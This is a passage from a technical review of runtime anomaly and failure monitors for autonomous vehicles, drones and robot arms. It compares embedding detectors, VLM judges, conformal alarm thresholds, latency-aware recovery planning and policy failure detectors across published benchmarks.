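CLIP also had an advantage in reaching its false positive rate of 0.05, because the stored images included ordinary views of the routes used in the test. The simulated car had driven these routes with and without the staged anomalies, so the detector could compare a street containing a strange billboard with nearly the same street without it. This is a reasonable test for a taxi fleet that drives the same roads every day, but not for a car on a new road.

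Sinha and colleagues repeated the test after removing every stored image taken on the routes where anomalies appeared. CLIP's false positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.57, and its recall rose from 0.86 to 0.99 because it now flagged most images. They attribute the false alarms to CLIP's embeddings, which mix appearance with meaning, so an unfamiliar row of buildings can raise the anomaly score as much as a hazard does.

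Text embeddings held up better because an object list leaves out most of a street's appearance. Mistral's recall stayed about the same, at 0.96, but its false positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.19. Nearly four times as many false alarms would be a serious problem in a car, although the paper describes the text detectors as unaffected by differences in appearance. The rate may have risen because new routes contain new combinations of objects as well as new scenery.

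### Looking at parts of the image

A single vector for a whole image doesn't show which part of the scene is strange. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, tried to locate the anomaly with DINOv2, a vision model trained on 142 million unlabeled images. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and produces an embedding for each. In one version, the monitor compares every patch embedding with the stored ones. In the other, two more models find and outline the objects, and the monitor averages the patch embeddings inside each outline to get one embedding per object. Both versions then discard very small flagged areas.

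The table shows recall followed by the false positive rate on the CARLA scenes.

| Monitor | Traffic lights on trucks | Stop signs on billboards | Strange objects | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embeddings | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.04 / 0.33 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
| Object embeddings | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.18 | 0.44 / 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 / 0.06 | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.62 / 0.08 | 0.33 / 0.03 |

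The version using patch embeddings was best at detecting elephants, boats and other objects absent from the stored images. It almost never detected a stop sign on a billboard, since the nominal drives contained both stop signs and billboards. When it flagged a truck carrying a traffic light, it sometimes marked only the truck, a Cybertruck, which did not appear in the nominal drives. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that this version mainly responds to visual novelty.

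Object embeddings were better at finding the lights on trucks, but they still missed 83% of the billboard scenes. This may be partly because the monitor scores each object separately, whereas a printed stop sign is harmless because of the billboard around it. Ronecker and colleagues suggest combining the embeddings with a graph of how the objects are arranged, which would restore some of the information about how objects relate that Mistral received in words.

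GPT-4o missed more anomalies than the object embeddings but raised far fewer false alarms, and their balanced accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.64 for the embeddings. The test was also stricter for the embeddings, whose detections counted only if the marked area overlapped the real anomaly sufficiently.

GPT-4o's low recall is surprising, given that the older GPT-4V caught 89% of anomalies in scenes from the same collection. The two papers used different prompts, which may account for some of the gap. In one case, GPT-4o identified the stop sign on a billboard but classified it as normal, calling it "an important safety reminder" without recognizing that a self-driving car might obey it.

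### Vision models on real road images

Staged simulator scenes are few and artificial. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, comparing four vision foundation models and five ways of scoring their embeddings. Their main nominal data were the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of urban driving scenes. The unfamiliar images included Lost and Found, which contains photographs of real road hazards, and Cityscapes images into which a generative model had painted new objects.

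The strongest combination paired embeddings from Grounding DINO, an object detector also trained on text, with a normalizing flow, a network that learns how densely the nominal embeddings fill each region of the space. A new image in a sparse region gets a high anomaly score. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 0.05. Keser and colleagues report the same results as error rates, with familiar images as the positive class.

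| Features and score | Real road hazards | Painted-in objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Same type of network trained on ImageNet, with a normalizing flow | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| GradNorm, using the car's own vision network | 0.57 | 0.06 |

ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, much narrower than the data used to train Grounding DINO. The first two rows use the same network design and the same kind of score, so the gap between their results must come largely from training. This is stronger evidence that broad pretraining helps than the CARLA tests are, although Grounding DINO was also trained on a different task. GradNorm, a statistical detector that uses the gradients of the monitored network, was the best of seven older methods on the real hazards. None of the seven caught more than 14% of the painted-in objects.

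The scoring method also mattered with Grounding DINO's embeddings, where average cosine similarity caught only 53% of the real hazards and 17% of the painted-in objects. But in Sinha and colleagues' text tests, most language models were about equally accurate with any of the scores once the records were complete. A simple similarity score may therefore work with one embedding model and fail with another.

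However, these detectors also react to changes unrelated to hazards. Keser and colleagues wanted their monitor to flag weather as well as new objects, and it flagged every image with heavy artificial fog. Several combinations also flagged every test image from Indian roads as unlike Cityscapes. Flagging those images is correct if the aim is to detect unfamiliar data, but an ordinary street in India is not a semantic anomaly.

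Unfamiliarity was somewhat related to error. Keser and colleagues took a network trained on Cityscapes to label each pixel by type, such as road or pedestrian, and ran it on the Indian images. Its mean overlap with the correct labels was 43.6%. When they kept only the quarter of images that their monitor rated most familiar, this rose to 49.4%. The monitor therefore selected somewhat easier images, but a system would have to reject three-quarters of its input to gain about six percentage points.

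Detecting a new object on the road may not require a foundation model. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight visual anomaly detectors on 1,850 simulated road frames, about 15% of which contained an object that did not belong there. The best detector reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.97 out of 1. One detector reached 0.95 with MobileNet, a small network designed for devices with little computing power. These scores are somewhat optimistic because Genilotti and colleagues chose each threshold on the test images. The test also did not cover the harder problem of detecting familiar objects in misleading roles.

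### Deciding whether the novelty matters

An embedding score measures how unfamiliar a scene is, not how dangerous it is. For each flagged scene, AESOP therefore uses a language model to decide whether the robot should continue or switch to a safe alternative, such as landing somewhere else. Sinha and colleagues tested this step on both dangerous air-taxi anomalies, such as a nearby fighter jet, and harmless ones, such as a plane on a known flight path.

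| Language model | Dangerous anomalies acted on | Harmless anomalies acted on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 with written reasoning | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), direct answer | 0.52 | 0.46 |

A small model was enough to produce good embeddings in the text tests, but Llama 2 did little better than chance at this task. GPT-4 caught many more of the dangerous cases when it wrote out its reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also tried the two steps together on a real drone. When the detector flagged a keyboard on the ground, which was not in its records, the language model classified it as irrelevant and let the drone land. When another drone was sitting on the landing box, the language model diverted the first drone. The records contained drones on the ground, but none on the landing box.

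*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes FIDeL, a system for robot arms that divides the work in the same way. FIDeL first compares the camera image with stored demonstrations of the task. If the image looks unusual, FIDeL sends it to a version of the VLM Qwen 2.5, along with the closest normal image, a description of the task and a heatmap of the suspicious area. The VLM then decides whether the difference is a failure or something harmless, such as a person walking past in the background.

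On a soldering task, Rolland and colleagues found that the embedding detector's specificity fell by 23 percentage points when they stopped counting alarms on harmless anomalies as correct detections. Adding the VLM recovered much of the loss. The full system had a recall of 0.86 and a false positive rate of 0.25 on harmless observations, and the VLM dismissed a few real failures.

A monitor can also learn to detect danger from a VLM's internal features. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a small trained score that uses features from an unmodified VLM. In simulated driving scenarios not used in training, the method flagged 89.6% of unsafe cases with Qwen and 88.4% with Cosmos, about 85 and 49 percentage points more than the same models caught when asked directly. Part of that gain comes from setting the threshold to catch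 about 90% of unsafe cases. But compared with a version that lacked the trained score, the method also cut the false positive rate by 44 points with Qwen and 55 with Cosmos, so the features seem to contain useful information about danger. The method needs examples labelled safe and unsafe, and the paper leaves semantic violations, such as failing to yield, to future work.

A reasoning step that follows a novelty detector can remove false alarms but cannot recover a hazard that the detector missed. If the detector catches 95% of hazards and the language model acts correctly on 89% of those, together they catch about 85%. If the detector flags 5% of harmless scenes and the language model acts on a tenth of those flagged, the combined false positive rate is 0.5%. These figures come from two different tests, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not predict how AESOP would perform.

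Some faults may barely affect the embedding. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, tested AESOP on 240 runs of a real robotic crane, in which a motor sometimes lost power or something struck the load. AESOP's average precision, which summarises how reliable its alarms are across thresholds, was 0.47 when precise motion tracking supplied the crane's position and 0.24 when ordinary cameras did, compared with 0.17 for random alarms. AESOP was designed to detect changes in what is in the scene, but a weak motor affects the crane's movement much more than the scene's contents. Beddow and colleagues' own system instead predicts the crane's next movement from the operator's commands and raises an alarm when the crane moves differently.

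## Setting the alarm threshold and responding in time

Designers usually have to choose a monitor's alarm threshold without examples of the hazards they want to catch. They can still limit the false positive rate using only nominal data, as long as conditions stay the same. But even a low rate can produce hundreds of false alarms an hour. A correct alarm is also useless if it comes after the car has reached the hazard.

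### Choosing a threshold from nominal data

AESOP, the two-stage monitor that Sinha and colleagues built, takes its alarm threshold from its stored nominal scenes. A scene scored against the full collection would match itself and get −1, the lowest possible score, so the researchers scored each scene against all the others instead. In their text tests, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these leave-one-out scores, so about 5% of the nominal scenes would have raised an alarm. The exact percentile mattered only moderately. With Mistral embeddings in the air-taxi scenarios, accuracy rose from 0.83 at the 75th percentile to 0.94 at the 95th.

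This method can make the threshold too strict when the stored scenes are video frames. Each frame has near-copies recorded just before and after it, so its leave-one-out score makes it look very familiar. Frames from a new drive have no such copies, so more than 5% of them may raise an alarm. Leaving out the whole drive that a frame came from when scoring it would avoid the problem.

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the percentile that comes with a guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version for detecting outliers. The designer scores *n* nominal scenes that played no part in building the detector, picks a tolerable false positive rate α, and uses the *k*-th smallest score as the threshold, where

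$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new harmless scene comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. With 99 nominal scenes and an α of 0.05, *k* is 95. The new scene raises a false alarm only if it ranks among the top five of 100, which has a probability of 5%.

The "+ 1" matters when data are scarce. With 20 scenes, the ordinary 95th percentile is the second-largest score, and a new harmless scene has a 2 in 21 chance of exceeding it, nearly double the intended 5%. The corrected rule uses the largest score, which lowers the chance to 1 in 21. With fewer than 19 scenes, no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. AESOP uses the uncorrected percentile, as does the robot failure detector in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which therefore treats its error level as approximate.

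The guarantee also holds only on average. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 10%, the actual rate for a given calibration set will typically fall between 8% and 12%. False alarms may also cluster in one kind of scene. If a tenth of a car's driving is at night, a monitor could flag half of all night scenes and no daytime ones and still average 5%. Setting separate thresholds for day and night would fix this if there is enough nominal data for each.

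The guarantee does not cover recall, so even a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it. In one of Angelopoulos and Bates's examples, a classifier limited to flagging 10% of harmless online comments caught 70% of the toxic ones, but that 70% could be measured only by testing on toxic comments. A designer therefore needs examples of anomalies to set a threshold by recall. Sinha and colleagues made some for their drone flights by placing unfamiliar objects in the scene, then chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of them.

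### Why the guarantee fails when conditions shift

The ranking argument requires the old and new scenes to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change of season or city breaks this condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior as causes. Such changes can produce many false alarms. For example, AESOP's image detector flagged most of the harmless images from routes missing from its records.

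Changing how a robot acts can also shift the scores. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating the safety margins of a group of robots changes how they move, which can invalidate a threshold calibrated on their earlier movements. A car that starts braking at alarms could have the same problem, because its encounters with traffic will differ from those of the car that recorded the nominal data.

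Angelopoulos and Bates describe two partial fixes. If the designer knows how the mix of scenes has changed, for instance that night driving has doubled, they can give night scores more weight when calculating the threshold. If conditions drift slowly, they can give recent scores more weight. The second fix loses little accuracy when recent scenes resemble the next one, but nobody can measure that resemblance exactly. It is also risky for safety monitoring, because if a camera slowly fails, the threshold rises with the anomaly scores and the monitor may never raise an alarm.

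Successive moments of one drive are not exchangeable either, since each closely resembles the last. Ward and colleagues therefore keep only the highest score from each run of the robot and set the threshold on those. The guarantee then covers complete runs, so at most a share α of harmless runs will contain any false alarm. A 5% limit per run is much stricter than a 5% limit per check, because each run includes many checks. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this approach simple but conservative, because the higher threshold lets more failures through.

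### The alarm budget

A monitor that checks twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour. At a false positive rate of 0.22, which Elhafsi and colleagues measured for their language model, it would produce 1,584 false alerts an hour. At 0.05, it would still produce 360, or one every ten seconds on average. If the 5% rate applied to one-hour trips instead of single checks, a trip with a false alarm would occur about once every 20 hours.

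Few of these alerts would be real. Suppose a car meets one real anomaly in ten hours of driving, and the anomaly stays in view for ten seconds. The anomaly then appears in 20 of the 72,000 checks. If the monitor flags 90% of those 20, it produces 18 real alerts. The table compares them with the false ones.

| False positive rate | False alerts per hour | False alerts in ten hours | Share of alerts that are real |
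|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1,584 | 15,836 | 1 in 881 |
| 0.05 | 360 | 3,599 | 1 in 201 |
| 0.005 | 36 | 360 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7 | 7 | 7 in 10 |

At the anomaly rate used here, 200 of every 201 alerts are false for a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, even though it looks good on a balanced test set. The false positive rate of 0.0001 in the last row is difficult to reach because a conformal threshold for it needs at least 9,999 nominal scenes. A car records that many in under an hour and a half, but most are near-copies of one another, so collecting enough independent scenes would take far more driving.

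Alerts usually come in bursts, because whatever triggers a false alert at one check is usually still in view at the next, half a second later. Ordinary traffic lights caused such bursts in Elhafsi and colleagues' drives. If a typical burst lasts ten seconds, it contains 20 alerts, so 360 alerts an hour amount to 18 interruptions, which is easier for an operator to handle.

Bursts also weaken a common remedy called debouncing, in which the system acts only after several alerts in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three in a row would cut a 5% false positive rate to 0.0125%, or about one false alarm an hour. But when errors come in bursts of 20, nearly every burst still triggers a false alarm. Runwal and colleagues recommend debouncing for their driving monitor, but their tests used five-second video windows that started two seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared three seconds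 of footage and could easily produce the same error.

### How long an answer takes

Sinha and colleagues timed the GPT models over the internet and their other models on the kind of small computer a drone can carry. The table adds the distance a car travels at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) while it waits for a response. The GPT times date from 2024.

| Model | Average time | Distance travelled |
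|---|---|---|
| MPNet, embedding only | 0.028 s | 0.8 m |
| Mistral, embedding only | 0.32 s | 10 m |
| GPT-3.5 with written reasoning | 3.1 s | 93 m |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.9 s | 566 m |

Embeddings are fast because the model processes the text once, whereas a written answer requires another pass for every token. Detecting the objects adds about 0.025 seconds. The gap remains on newer hardware. The 2026 video monitor of Adejumo and colleagues ran on a data-centre processor, yet a tenth of its clips took more than 110 seconds, over twice the median. A vehicle that waits for an answer must allow for these slow cases as well as the average.

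Runwal and colleagues tried to make a VLM fast enough to monitor a car as it drives. Their "semantic observer" would run once or twice a second alongside the driving software and switch the car to a fail-safe system when it detected a hazard. It uses Cosmos-Reason1, a 7-billion-parameter model that Nvidia tuned for robotics, and its answers in the video test were limited to three tokens. They report that optimisation cut the response time from roughly 25 seconds to about 500 milliseconds. They attribute the speedup to a faster method of computing attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to each other, and to quantization, which stores the model's parameters in fewer bits.

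The video test compared three number formats on 66 hazardous and 180 normal cases. All three versions used the faster attention method.

| Format | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits, not compressed) | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.485 s |
| INT8 (8 bits) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.787 s |
| NF4 (4 bits) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.436 s |

The uncompressed version already answered in under half a second, so compression can explain little of the speedup. INT8 was slower than the uncompressed version because it requires extra conversions. NF4 saved 0.05 seconds but missed 59 of the 66 hazards. It still had the highest accuracy because most cases were normal and it rarely raised an alarm. NF4 had performed slightly better than INT8 on still photographs of road damage, so a designer could not have predicted from that test how many hazards it would miss.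 Designers need to test a compressed model on the kind of input it will receive in use.

Runwal and colleagues set targets of 80% precision and 90% recall, and state that the system meets the precision target. But the 82.8% precision they report comes from the photographs, 79% of which showed damage. On video, precision was about 38% with either BF16 or INT8. At the hypothetical anomaly rate above, 80% precision would require a false positive rate of about 0.00006, thousands of times lower than the one they measured. They conclude that the observer must not be a car's only safety layer until its recall improves.

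The model's answer time is also only part of the delay. If a new window starts every two seconds, a hazard that appears just after one window closes won't be captured until the next one closes two seconds later. The answer takes another half second, and if the system requires two alerts in a row, that adds two more seconds. In those 4.5 seconds, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 135 metres. Running the observer more often, as Runwal and colleagues intend, would shorten the delay.

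### Keeping several plans open

AESOP has to wait for its slow model only after an alarm. Similarly, *MemoVAD* (2026) monitors surveillance video with a small detector on the device that queries a VLM in the cloud only about uncertain or novel clips. But a drone in flight may pass the last point from which it could reach a safe landing site before an answer arrives.

AESOP's planner addresses this by planning for the delay. The designer first specifies recovery regions, such as an alternative landing site or a holding zone, where the drone can remain safely for as long as necessary. Many times a second, the planner then computes one path to the drone's goal and several recovery paths, each ending in a different region. Two rules connect these paths:

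1. The path to the goal and the recovery paths begin with the same first move, so normal flight never closes off every escape.
2. The recovery paths stay identical for *K* seconds, the longest time that the slow model should need to answer.

When the detector raises an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of the recovery paths. It tends to slow down and, in the simulations, to descend. Every recovery region on the list is still reachable when the language model's answer arrives, and the drone then either flies to the region the language model chose or resumes its task. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen region within a fixed time if the planner's model of the drone's motion is correct, a recovery path exists at the start, and the answer comes within *K* seconds.

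In 500 simulated flights, each with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment and an assumed maximum delay of 1.5 seconds, the AESOP planner reached the language model's chosen region 100% of the time. A planner that looked for an escape only after the model's answer arrived succeeded in 15% of flights. Another, which kept recovery paths ready but continued toward its goal while it waited, succeeded in 23%.

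The perfect score was expected because the simulation satisfied the conditions of the proof. The more useful result is that the other two planners did so badly with a delay of only 1.5 seconds. That delay was based on another group's experience with GPT-4, and is less than a tenth of the 18.9 seconds that Sinha and colleagues measured for GPT-4 with written reasoning. For the real drone, they used the faster GPT-3.5, timed 500 queries and set *K* to 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of them. No answer came late in their flights, but about one in 20 would over many flights, and they leave the choice of a default action for that case to future work. The method is also better suited to a drone that can hover than to a car on a freeway, which may have nowhere safe to wait 19 seconds for an answer.

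### Preparing escapes in advance

Recovery regions chosen by hand are of little use in places the designer did not foresee. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which uses foundation models to find recovery regions and does the slow work before any alarm.

During normal operation, FORTRESS gives a VLM the camera image and a general strategy written by a person, such as landing on an empty flat roof. The VLM marks suitable points in the image, which FORTRESS converts to positions in space and stores. A language model also lists ways things could go wrong in this environment, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". An embedding model then measures how far each phrase lies from descriptions of scenes known to be safe. For each phrase, FORTRESS sets a distance threshold that nearly all the safe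 descriptions exceed, using a percentile as for an anomaly threshold. A new description closer to the phrase than this threshold counts as unsafe. For example, "person on a ladder" is too close to "Worker Injury", though a ladder alone can pass.

After an alarm, a motion planner searches for a path around obstacles and unsafe areas to one of the stored positions. If it finds none, it tries another position. On drone hardware, finding landing points took 5.8 seconds and listing the dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model, but both steps happened before the alarm. After it, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and the path search 1.28 seconds on average.

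Ganai and colleagues also tested the safety check on descriptions from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. With the best embedding model, it caught 82% of the unsafe descriptions and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model asked directly, caught all the unsafe ones but flagged 30% of the safe ones. Voyage AI's embedding model was the best on descriptions from a simulated boat, where it caught 97% of the unsafe ones, but it caught only 59% on the real robot. A designer would therefore need some unsafe examples to choose an embedding model.

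Information prepared early can also go out of date. A roof that was empty when the VLM chose it may have people on it when the drone needs to land. The fast check can catch this if the drone's object detector recognises the people. FORTRESS also assumes that the safe place stays still, so it cannot yet plan an escape such as merging into a lane of moving traffic.

### Matching the response to the alarm

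A system can respond to an alarm in several ways, and the more forceful ones do more harm when the alarm is false.

| Response | Value when the alarm is real | Cost when the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the scene | Engineers can fix the problem later, but the current trip gets no protection | Storage and time spent reviewing |
| Slow down | More time for a second check and a shorter stopping distance | A delay, and some risk from traffic behind |
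| Hand over to a person or backup system | A different judgement of the scene | An unnecessary transfer, and an operator who may learn to ignore alarms |
| Stop or divert | The system avoids the hazard if the stopping place is safe | An abandoned trip, or a collision if the car stops in fast traffic |

Runwal and colleagues rate these errors on the A-to-D scale of ISO 26262, a road-vehicle safety standard, where D is the most serious. They give a missed hazard a D and a needless switch to the fail-safe system a B. These ratings favour sensitive thresholds, but false alerts limit how sensitive a threshold can be. At 360 false alerts an hour, logging is the only response in the table that a car could make every time. Even at the 0.0001 rate in the earlier example, a car that stopped at every alert would make a needless stop about every 83 minutes.

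A designer can use a sensitive threshold for mild responses and require stronger evidence for forceful ones. AESOP slows the drone at the first alarm and diverts it only if the language model confirms the need. But even the mild response can't be triggered too often. If 360 false alerts an hour each triggered a separate wait of 4.3 seconds, the drone would spend almost 26 minutes of every hour waiting. With GPT-4's average wait of 18.9 seconds, the total would exceed an hour. In that case, the drone could keep flying normally only if the alerts came in bursts that a single query could resolve.

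## Judging from video whether a robot is failing

A robot can fail in a scene with nothing strange in it. In Elhafsi and colleagues' block-sorting test, the robot arm often failed with no extra object on the table, so a monitor that checked only the scene would have had nothing to flag. The arm ran on a learned policy, a neural network trained on demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. To catch a policy's mistakes, a monitor has to watch the robot and judge whether it is completing the task.

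*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a failure monitor with two detectors. A statistical test checks for erratic movement, and a VLM checks video for cases where the robot moves smoothly but does the wrong thing.

### Comparing one plan with the next

The policies in Sentinel's tests plan several movements ahead and replan before finishing the current plan. The real robot, for example, predicts its next 16 movements, carries out four and then makes a new plan of 16. The last 12 movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 12 of the new one. These overlapping predictions mostly agree when the policy is working normally and often conflict when it is behaving erratically.

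A comparison of single plans would raise many false alarms, because these are diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a plan. The same camera image can produce one plan that passes an obstacle on the left and another that passes it on the right, and both may be fine. Sentinel's statistical test, called STAC, therefore samples a batch of plans each time and compares the old batch with the new one. If half of the plans go left and half go right in both batches, STAC finds little disagreement. It adds up the disagreement over the run:

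$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big),\qquad t=jk$$

*k* is the number of movements the robot makes between plans, and *j* is the number of times it has replanned. $\bar\pi$ is the old batch's predictions for the shared moments, $\tilde\pi$ is the new batch's, and *D* is a statistical distance between them. Summing the distances lets STAC detect a slight jitter that never produces one large jump.

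STAC needs only successful runs to set its threshold, which is the 95th percentile of their final totals. Since the total never falls during a run, this threshold limits false alarms over the whole run, like the per-run thresholds that Ward and colleagues use. But Agia and colleagues had only ten successful runs to set the threshold for the real robot, too few to guarantee false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs.

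The sum may also make STAC look somewhat better than it is. A run can end as soon as the robot finishes the task, so failed runs tend to last longer and accumulate more disagreement. Part of STAC's recall may come from measuring how long the run has lasted.

### Watching for progress

A policy can also repeat the same wrong plan, which leaves STAC little to detect because successive plans agree. Sentinel uses a VLM to detect these cases, usually GPT-4o in the tests. The VLM receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It writes questions about what the robot has done, answers them, and then labels the run "ok" or "failure". The time limit matters because a slow robot halfway through a task can look much like one that is stuck.

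The table shows results for two simulated robots closing a box, where most failures were erratic, and for a real robot pushing a chair under a table. Each cell gives recall followed by the false positive rate.

| Task | STAC | GPT-4o with video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | 0.99 / 0.06 | 0.77 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.13 |
| Pushing a chair (real, 20 runs) | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.10 |

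The VLM added little to box closing, where STAC already caught nearly everything. It helped much more in simulated tests that mainly produced failures of progress. STAC alone caught 44% of those failures. Adding the VLM raised this to 93%, but also raised the false positive rate by seven percentage points.

The VLM needed video to judge whether a robot was failing. When GPT-4o was given only the latest image of the box-closing robots, it labelled every run a failure, including the successful ones.

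In box closing, novelty again predicted failure poorly. Agia and colleagues tested box sizes outside the range in the demonstrations, and the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. A detector that compared CLIP embeddings with those of earlier runs flagged all of these successes, while STAC flagged 7% of them.

The chair test is the only one on a real robot, and it contained ten failures. A monitor with a true recall of 0.75 would catch all ten failures about once in 18 such tests. The task also suited both detectors, because in most failures the chair rotated away from the robot, which made the policy erratic and was easy to see on video.

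Speed is a greater problem for the VLM. On boxes of unfamiliar size, it detected failures an average of 21 seconds into a 24-second task, compared with 15 seconds for STAC. GPT-4o also took an average of 14 seconds to answer. Agia and colleagues argue that failures of progress rarely need an urgent response. That is reasonable for a robot that has stalled, but less reasonable for one that is pouring coffee beside the cup.

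*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports the same experiments and numbers. It presents Sentinel as an example of a broader design, a hierarchy of detectors, each detecting failures at a different level of detail. The thesis also pairs monitoring with a way to trace failures back to the training demonstrations that influenced them, since an alarm does not show what went wrong.

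Its descriptions of the test tasks show that how a failure looks doesn't always indicate which detector will catch it. In one simulated task, the policy has to push a T-shaped block onto a target. It often leaves the block in the right place but facing the wrong way, which looks like a failure of progress, yet STAC's balanced accuracy on this task was above 0.90. In another task, the robots drop a cloth before reaching the object they are meant to cover, but they move so smoothly that STAC detects the failure poorly.

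### Reading the policy's internal signals

Sentinel's tests used a separate policy for each task. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a VLM further trained to produce movements, which can follow many instructions. The thesis still lists monitoring such large policies as future work, but other researchers have tried STAC on them, with mixed results.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) compared six detectors on two VLAs, X-VLA and the larger π0.5. Across a large set of simulated tasks, STAC was the best detector with X-VLA and the worst with π0.5. On real robots running X-VLA, it was the worst on five of six tasks. The researchers were promoting their own detector and may have tuned STAC less carefully. Still, the reversals suggest that a designer cannot assume STAC will work with a new policy without testing it.

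Other detectors use the policy's hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an image. SAFE trains a small network on successful and failed runs to predict failure from these states. FAIL-Detect learns how hidden states or images are distributed in successful runs and flags unlikely ones. FIPER combines how novel the robot's observations are with how widely the policy's sampled movements vary.

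*Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested these detectors on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures. The paper's own method, the progress probe, is a linear formula that uses the hidden states to estimate how much of the task remains. It raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the pace of successful runs. Robometer is a VLM trained on robot videos to estimate progress. The last column shows how well each detector worked on tasks left out of its training.

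| Detector | What it reads | Trained on failures? | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (simpler version) | Hidden states | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress probe | Hidden states | No | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| FAIL-Detect | Hidden states | No | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FIPER, novelty part | Camera images | No | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| FIPER, movement part | Sampled movements | No | 0.79 | 0.84 |
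| STAC | Sampled movements | No | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Robometer | Video | Yes | 0.78 | Not tested |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Video | Yes | 0.92 | Not tested |

The fine-tuned VLM was no better than the best detectors that read hidden states, and it took 550 milliseconds per check, compared with 0.12 for SAFE and 0.026 for the progress probe. FAIL-Detect and the novelty part of FIPER did much worse on new tasks, probably because everything about a new task is unfamiliar. The table understates the performance of FIPER, which normally uses its two parts together.

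A high AUROC did not guarantee early warning. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best detector Bhardwaj and colleagues timed had caught only 37% of failures by the middle of a run. By the end, the best had caught 77%.

VLA-FAIL, the detector that Seligmann and colleagues propose, raises an alarm if either of two checks that need little computation does. The first computes the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those from its training data. The second compares overlapping plans, as STAC does, but uses only the plans the robot follows and divides their disagreement by the robot's speed, since a small error matters more during slow, precise work.

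Across 12 combinations of policy and real task, VLA-FAIL's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. It increased the policy's computing time by only 1.3% to 2.2%, but it needs the data used to fine-tune the policy, access to its last layer and a policy whose plans overlap.

All of these detectors need some access to the policy, so someone who buys a robot with closed software may be unable to use them. Their thresholds can also stop working when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that SAFE-style detectors can warn late or miss failures when the scene or the wording of the instruction differs from the calibration runs. Training the detector on deliberately altered scenes and instructions made it more reliable.

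### Can a VLM tell whether the task succeeded?

A VLM that judges only video avoids these requirements and can in principle monitor any robot. Researchers already use VLMs this way to score policies, filter training data and decide when a robot should try again. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how reliable those judgements are.

FailBench contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which recorded real robots. About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people staged or constructed most of the others. Each model receives the instruction and a recording of the finished attempt, then judges whether the robot succeeded. This is easier than Sentinel's task because the model does not have to predict how an unfinished attempt will end.

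All 13 detectors were VLMs. Six were general-purpose, two were trained for robot work, and five were fine-tuned to detect robot failures. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.77, so it was wrong about one time in four. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, reached 0.75, and GPT-4o reached 0.69. The test did not include the largest commercial models of 2026, which may do better.

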